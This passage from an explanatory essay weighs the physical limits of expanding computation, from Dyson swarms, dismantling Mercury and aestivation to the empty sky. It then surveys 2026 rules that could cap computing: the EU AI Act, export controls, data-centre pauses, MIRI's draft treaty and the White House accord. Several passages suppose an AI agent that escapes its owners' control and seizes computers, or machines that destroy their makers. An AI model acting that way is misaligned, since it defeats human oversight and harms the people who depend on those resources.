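- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Making the material into collectors and putting them in the right orbits takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

With these figures, Mercury would be dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, equal to 79 minutes of the Sun's output. On these assumptions, a square metre of collectors near Mercury collects enough energy in a year to lift the material for more than a hundred more. The project's length therefore depends mostly on the five-year processing time. If processing took 50 years, the project would last a few centuries.

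Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling Mercury's core, but the heat produced by the work itself is a more serious difficulty. Lifting most of the planet in four years takes an average of about 1.4 × 10^22 watts. If additional heat equal to a tenth of that power were released at the surface, each square metre would have to shed 19 million watts and would be hot enough to boil iron. Keeping the surface at 1,000 K, still too hot for most machinery, would stretch the job to more than 1,300 years. The builders could shorten this by carrying heat away in the material they throw off or by spreading rubble over a much larger area. Thirty-one years looks far too optimistic, although even 10,000 years would be short compared with the life of the Sun.

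The Earth would be much harder to convert than Mercury. Pulling it apart would take about 2.5 × 10^32 joules. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would supply only about 6% of that, and collecting the full amount from the sunlight that falls on the Earth would take some 45 million years. A finished swarm could pull the Earth apart with about a week of the Sun's output. An AI could cover the Earth's surface with machines using energy found on the planet, but it would need a great deal of power from space before it could turn the whole planet into machines.

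Armstrong and Sandberg argue that once the swarm exists, spreading to other galaxies takes little extra effort. They imagine self-copying probes with a payload of 30 grams. Launching enough of them to reach every accessible galaxy would use at most six hours of the swarm's power. The probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about four billion at 99% of it. With payloads of 500 tons, the upper end of existing designs, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years. The six-hour estimate assumes that engineers can fit an AI, a mine and a factory into 30 grams. Acorns show that a small object can grow into a large structure, but they need soil, air and water to do it.

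Even expansion on that scale could not sustain a fixed growth rate. At 15% growth a year, energy use would equal the Sun's entire output in about 204 years, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's formulas. About 33 years later, the frontier would have to move faster than light to keep up, so growth would have to slow from then on.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible might have a reason to wait. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so the same amount of energy allows more computation in a colder universe. The radiation left over from the Big Bang now has a temperature of about 3 K. As the universe expands, it will cool towards a minimum near 3 × 10^-30 K, which it will reach in about 1.4 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation could carry out up to 10^30 times as much computation by saving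 its energy until then. They call this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer.

Sandberg and colleagues offered the idea as an explanation for why we see no aliens. It requires civilisations that matured long before ours, expanded over large volumes, solved their internal conflicts and could defend what they held. At least some of them must then have gone to sleep in a way that is hard to detect. A civilisation that discounts the future would normally not wait so long, but Sandberg and colleagues argue that one running as software could pause itself and experience the trillion years as an instant.

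Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the hypothesis wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of disorder only by sending it into the background radiation. A computer can instead use a hot block and a cold block of matter. Heat flowing from one to the other drives an engine that moves disorder from the computer's memory into the cold block. This works until both blocks reach the same temperature, and the number of bits it can erase doesn't depend on the temperature of the background radiation. The universe is full of matter that is hotter, colder or more orderly than its surroundings, so a civilisation can start computing now without losing anything later.

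Waiting makes sense only after the civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. By then everything it owns is at the same temperature, and the only remaining temperature difference is with the cooling background radiation. If everything it owns were at 300 K, waiting until the background is ten times colder than today would allow about ten times as many bit erasures.

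Bennett and colleagues make the stronger argument about when to start computing, though they admit that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe. In either version of the scenario, the civilisation's patience would not protect an inhabited planet. In the original version, the civilisation expands and secures its raw materials before it sleeps, and it has reason to stop stars from wasting fuel. In the corrected version, it has no reason to sleep yet and an extra reason to seize matter, because even cold, inert material can contain radiation that the civilisation wants to control.

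### Silent skies

A swarm of computers around another star would dim the star's visible light and glow in the infrared. A swarm running at 300 K would shine most strongly at a wavelength of about ten micrometres, which existing telescopes can detect. Astronomers have looked for such swarms but confirmed none.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Apparently none has, which is puzzling if expansion is as easy as they argue. Building on this scale might be harder than it looks, or perhaps nobody wants to do it.

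An empty sky might also mean that nobody else is there. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that we are so uncertain about how life and intelligence arise that we should not be surprised to be alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. If so, the empty sky is weak evidence about what advanced civilisations do.

How much the absence of visible swarms should change our beliefs depends on how likely it is that we are alone. Suppose someone assigns a 50% chance to advanced civilisations always building visible swarms and a 50% chance to their never doing so. Seeing no swarms should lower the first probability to 29% if there is a 40% chance that we are alone, to 47% if that chance is 90%, and to about 1% if it is 1%.

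We also could not have evolved in a region that another civilisation had already converted. A civilisation expanding at 99% of the speed of light from a billion light years away would become visible only about ten million years before it arrived. Observers are therefore likely to see empty skies for most of their history even if such civilisations exist. For the same reason, an empty sky is little reason to worry less about AI. It is slight evidence against the idea that many civilisations produce machines that convert everything around them, and no evidence about machines that destroy their makers and then stop.

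### Permitted by physics, not yet built

No step in the scenario breaks a known physical law, but most of them depend on machines that nobody has made.

| Step | Why known physics permits it | Engineering that nobody has demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Covering much of the land with computers and power plants | Sunlight and ordinary materials are enough | None in principle; only the scale is new |
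| Overheating the Earth with waste heat | The oceans hold enough fusion fuel | Commercial fusion, and an industry that doubles every year or two |
| Building a Dyson swarm | Separate collectors can orbit the Sun and radiate their heat away | Factories in space that copy themselves, and traffic control for countless collectors |
| Taking a planet apart | The Sun supplies enough energy | Mining a hot metal core and removing the heat of the work |
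| Sending probes to other galaxies | They can travel below the speed of light | A tiny self-copying factory that still works after millions of years or more |
| Making computronium near Lloyd's limits | No known law rules it out | Any practical design |

How long the missing engineering would take is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely work out how difficult a Dyson sphere would be to build. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is one of the more detailed attempts, but it leaves the problem of how to remove heat largely unsolved. A superintelligence might design better machines than people can, but it would still have to build and test them, and each generation of factories would take time to produce the next.

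The most uncertain steps, such as dismantling a planet, matter least to people now alive. Solar panels, data centres and enough construction equipment would be enough to take away the farmland that people depend on, even if fusion power never works.

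## Rules and agreements that could limit the growth of computing

People who want to keep their farmland would need rules that stop the growth of computing long before it reaches physical limits. Governments have one advantage, because computing power is much easier to control than software.

### Chips are harder to hide than code

Anyone with a copy of an AI model can send it abroad in minutes, but chips have to be physically shipped, and few companies can make them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a digest of a draft treaty, explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could therefore count most new chips by watching a small number of factories. The largest data centres are also easy to see in satellite images, as Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger showed.

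Better algorithms erode this advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the treaty, cites a trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about four years to carry out 10^24 operations, the size at which the treaty would ban training. After four years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 18 days. They would draw about 22 kilowatts, no more than a public charging point for electric cars, so no satellite would spot them.

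Developers might also spread one large training job over many small sites to hide it. Hidden computing is a serious concern for people who fear a single dangerous model, but it matters less for farmland, because data centres covering a whole province could not be kept secret.

Data centres in orbit would be harder to regulate in some ways and easier in others. They have no neighbours to object and need no grid connection, and inspectors couldn't visit them. But few companies can launch thousands of tons of computers, and the launches are easy to detect.

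### Reporting duties above a training threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half speed would perform that many in 23 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists loss of control over the AI as one such harm.

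Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The regulatory threshold for AI models also dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not promised an update (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

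Even a well-staffed office with an up-to-date threshold would not limit compute. A company may train a model of any size if it reports the model and manages the risks. The threshold also applies only to the operations used to train one model, so a company that runs an old model on a million extra chips takes on no new duty. The 20 million H100-equivalents in the world's data centres in mid-2026 could carry out 10^25 operations in about 17 minutes.

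### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It later added high-bandwidth memory. In late 2026 these controls were still holding Huawei back, but they depend on current politics. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

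Buyers can get around export controls by smuggling chips or by renting them in a third country. The main weakness of the controls as a limit on total computing, though, is that they mostly affect where chips go rather than how many are made. As long as every chip finds a buyer, one that Nvidia can't sell in China will probably be sold somewhere else, such as Texas. The world total falls only to the extent that Chinese factories, which are short of machines and memory, fail to make their own chips.

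### Pauses on building data centres

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to pause permits for very large new data centres, for up to a year. According to Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, the state had only 205 megawatts of existing capacity, compared with 17,378 in Virginia, although developers had plans for almost 9,800 more in New York.

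Local pauses on data centers have limited growth even less. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026), SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 pauses against the records of individual projects and found that they were likely to delay three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should open across the country in 2027. Most pauses freeze only new applications, so they don't affect projects already approved, and some expire before later projects would need approval. SpaceX's planned site at Brownsville, Texas, escaped the city's pause because the city had removed the land from its limits.

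The November elections may widen the limits on data centers. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause, and at least 36 of 41 local votes won by the side that wanted limits. In New Mexico, legislators proposed a statewide pause in July, and colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor had promised to impose one on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

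The likely delay is still short. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that a renewed pause in Texas will delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity if it lasts until September 2027. If the pauses went on for another year, American capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177. At the average pace in the forecast, builders would make up the difference in less than three months.

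A national ban would be much stronger. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would stop work on any data centre used for AI "at scale", and on others above 20 megawatts if they have dense racks or liquid cooling. It covers upgrades as well as new buildings, so companies might not be able to replace old chips with faster ones. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which is meant to keep the industry from moving abroad.

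The ban would end once Congress passed laws that require government approval of AI products, share the gains with workers, and protect electricity customers, the environment and local communities. The bill could stop growth for years, or for a few months if Congress acted quickly. Growth could then resume without limit, because none of those conditions sets a maximum amount of computing.

### Charging for power and water

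Other rules let developers build but regulate the effects. California passed seven such laws in September 2026, most of which take effect in January. Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026) explains that operators must report their energy and water use, many projects will lose exemptions from environmental review, and regulators will write tariffs to keep the cost of new power lines off household bills.

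Virginia will require customers who sign contracts from January to commit for 14 years and put up collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a one-gigawatt site, that is up to $1.5 billion, or about 3% of the construction cost. A rich company can afford this, but a speculator who has reserved grid capacity without a customer may give up. Rystad Energy expects such terms to matter more in the long run than the pauses, though its forecast already excluded most speculative projects.

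Permits can block a project. An on-site gas plant needs an air permit, and Cleanview finds that 56 gigawatts of planned capacity in the states expecting pauses includes such plants. A developer who switches to solar power and recirculates its cooling water avoids much of the permitting. This benefits the neighbours, but the total amount of computing can still grow.

### Licences for orbit

The FCC's approval of SpaceX's million satellites limits the size of the fleet, because a larger one would need another licence. But its deadlines push the company to launch faster, and the agency is concerned with radio interference and debris, not how much computing a satellite does. Cleanview notes that after the November elections Musk wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Tighter rules on the ground may therefore move some of the growth into space.

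The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or by occupation. It also makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on appropriation extends to mining. Under a 2015 American law, citizens can own what they extract, so SpaceX could own the metal from a lunar mine but not the ground it came from. Taking Mercury apart would be hard to describe as anything but appropriation by use. But no agency enforces the treaty, and it sets no limit on energy or computing.

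### Proposals for an international ceiling

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that countries ban the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. MIRI's draft, published in November 2025 and written for the United States and China to sign first, works the idea out in much more detail:

| What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|
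| Training above 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 | Banned |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Factories that make AI chips | Monitored or closed |
| Research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier | Restricted or banned |

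These limits are strict enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 whose training Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because the yearly threefold gain from better algorithms would otherwise bring dangerous training within reach of home computers.

To verify all this, intelligence agencies and police would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips, and either country could demand an inspection at short notice. Chips in orbit would be a serious problem because nobody could inspect them after launch. Judging by power alone, each of SpaceX's planned satellites could run at least 80 H100s, five times the limit for an unmonitored cluster.

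A country suspected of cheating would have five days to answer. Penalties would start with extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware, then escalate to sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility, but they would have to justify the attacks publicly and end them once the forbidden work stopped. But the treaty's council would have to decide unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China. If one of them cheated, the other would probably have to act alone. A country could leave with a year's notice.

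The draft caps the size of training runs but not the number of chips, so companies could keep building monitored data centres and running approved models in them indefinitely. It would still make it easier to cap total computing later, because it would create a register of nearly every large cluster and put inspectors in the chip factories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for even the present version does not exist.

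### The White House accord and the next Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its terms. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and the AI chip designer AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

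None of these terms limits compute. A company could follow them all and still double its data centres each year. Trump continues to support building more. The accord might reduce the risk that an AI agent seizes computers, since it includes a request that companies keep their systems from accidentally breaking into others.

The Congress that sits from January 2027 could go further. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that a data center moratorium was not on the agenda in July. After the Democrats won both houses, a group of current and incoming members called for one on 17 November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee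 that handles energy, had backed a moratorium in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. The House has already passed a milder measure that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the electricity costs they cause, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

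These bills will lapse if they don't become law by January, and their sponsors will have to start again. Trump could veto a moratorium, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law that makes data centres pay the costs they create therefore looks much more likely than a national moratorium.

### The case against limits

Supporters of fast AI development expect it to help cure diseases and speed up science, and a pause would delay any such benefits. How strong this objection is depends on what the rule limits. A cap on training would rule out stronger models, though MIRI's draft exempts narrow medical and scientific systems. A cap on the number of chips might delay fewer benefits, because the computing needed for a given result has been falling so fast that a fixed stock of chips could do more work every year. However, some of that progress came from experiments on ever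 more chips, and nobody knows how much of it would continue under a cap.

The economic losses are easier to measure, but also to exaggerate. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023, as WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* reports. Virginia has more data centres than almost any other state, and its legislature's auditors credit them with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of output a year. The industry's total must therefore include many jobs that are only loosely connected to data centres. A pause on construction would also leave existing data centres open.

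Senator John Fetterman objected that "a moratorium is China First", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. China's shortage of chips would make it harder to build a large lead after that, but a long pause would give it time to overcome the shortage. This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, but it becomes weak if other countries stop too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined it.

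Limits could also concentrate power. A freeze would make existing data centres a scarce asset and protect their owners from new competitors, and under a treaty like MIRI's, governments would track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, thinks the danger is the people who own the technology, and someone with that view might see the treaty's inspectors as another danger.

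The present rules are meant to address dangerous models or local nuisance, so they fit this scenario badly. A company could satisfy the EU's AI Act, California's laws and the White House accord while covering a large part of a continent with solar-powered data centres, as long as it ran one old, well-tested model, paid for its grid connections and built only where the county agreed. This is hardly urgent, because today's data centres take up so little land. If it became urgent, a law that protected farms and homes from every kind of builder would be simpler than a ceiling on computing, provided that people still had the power to pass it.

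### Which drivers the tools would slow

No law directly restrains an AI agent that has escaped its owners' control. Rules can only make such an agent less likely, or leave it fewer machines to seize. Companies and rich enthusiasts need permits, suppliers and customers, so rules affect them more. The ratings in the table are rough judgments and hold only if governments enforce each rule.

| Tool | An AI agent that wants compute | An automated economy | People who want as much computation as possible |
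|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting above a training threshold | Slightly, if checks expose a dangerous model in time | No | No |
| Chip export controls | Slightly, by leaving fewer chips to seize in some countries | In the restricted countries, with some growth moving elsewhere | Only buyers in the restricted countries |
| Local and state pauses | Hardly | By months | By months, and may push them towards orbit |
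| National ban on building and upgrading | Somewhat, by leaving fewer machines to seize | Strongly in that country while the ban lasts | Strongly on the ground, but not in orbit |
| Energy and water rules | No | Somewhat, by raising costs | Little, if they are rich enough |
| Satellite licences and space law | No | In space, if governments refuse licences | In space, if governments refuse licences |
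| International cap on training, with monitored chips | Strongly, by blocking more capable agents and revealing missing chips | Somewhat, by blocking the AI it would need | Little, unless members also cap the number of chips |
| White House accord | Slightly, if the companies keep to it | No | No |
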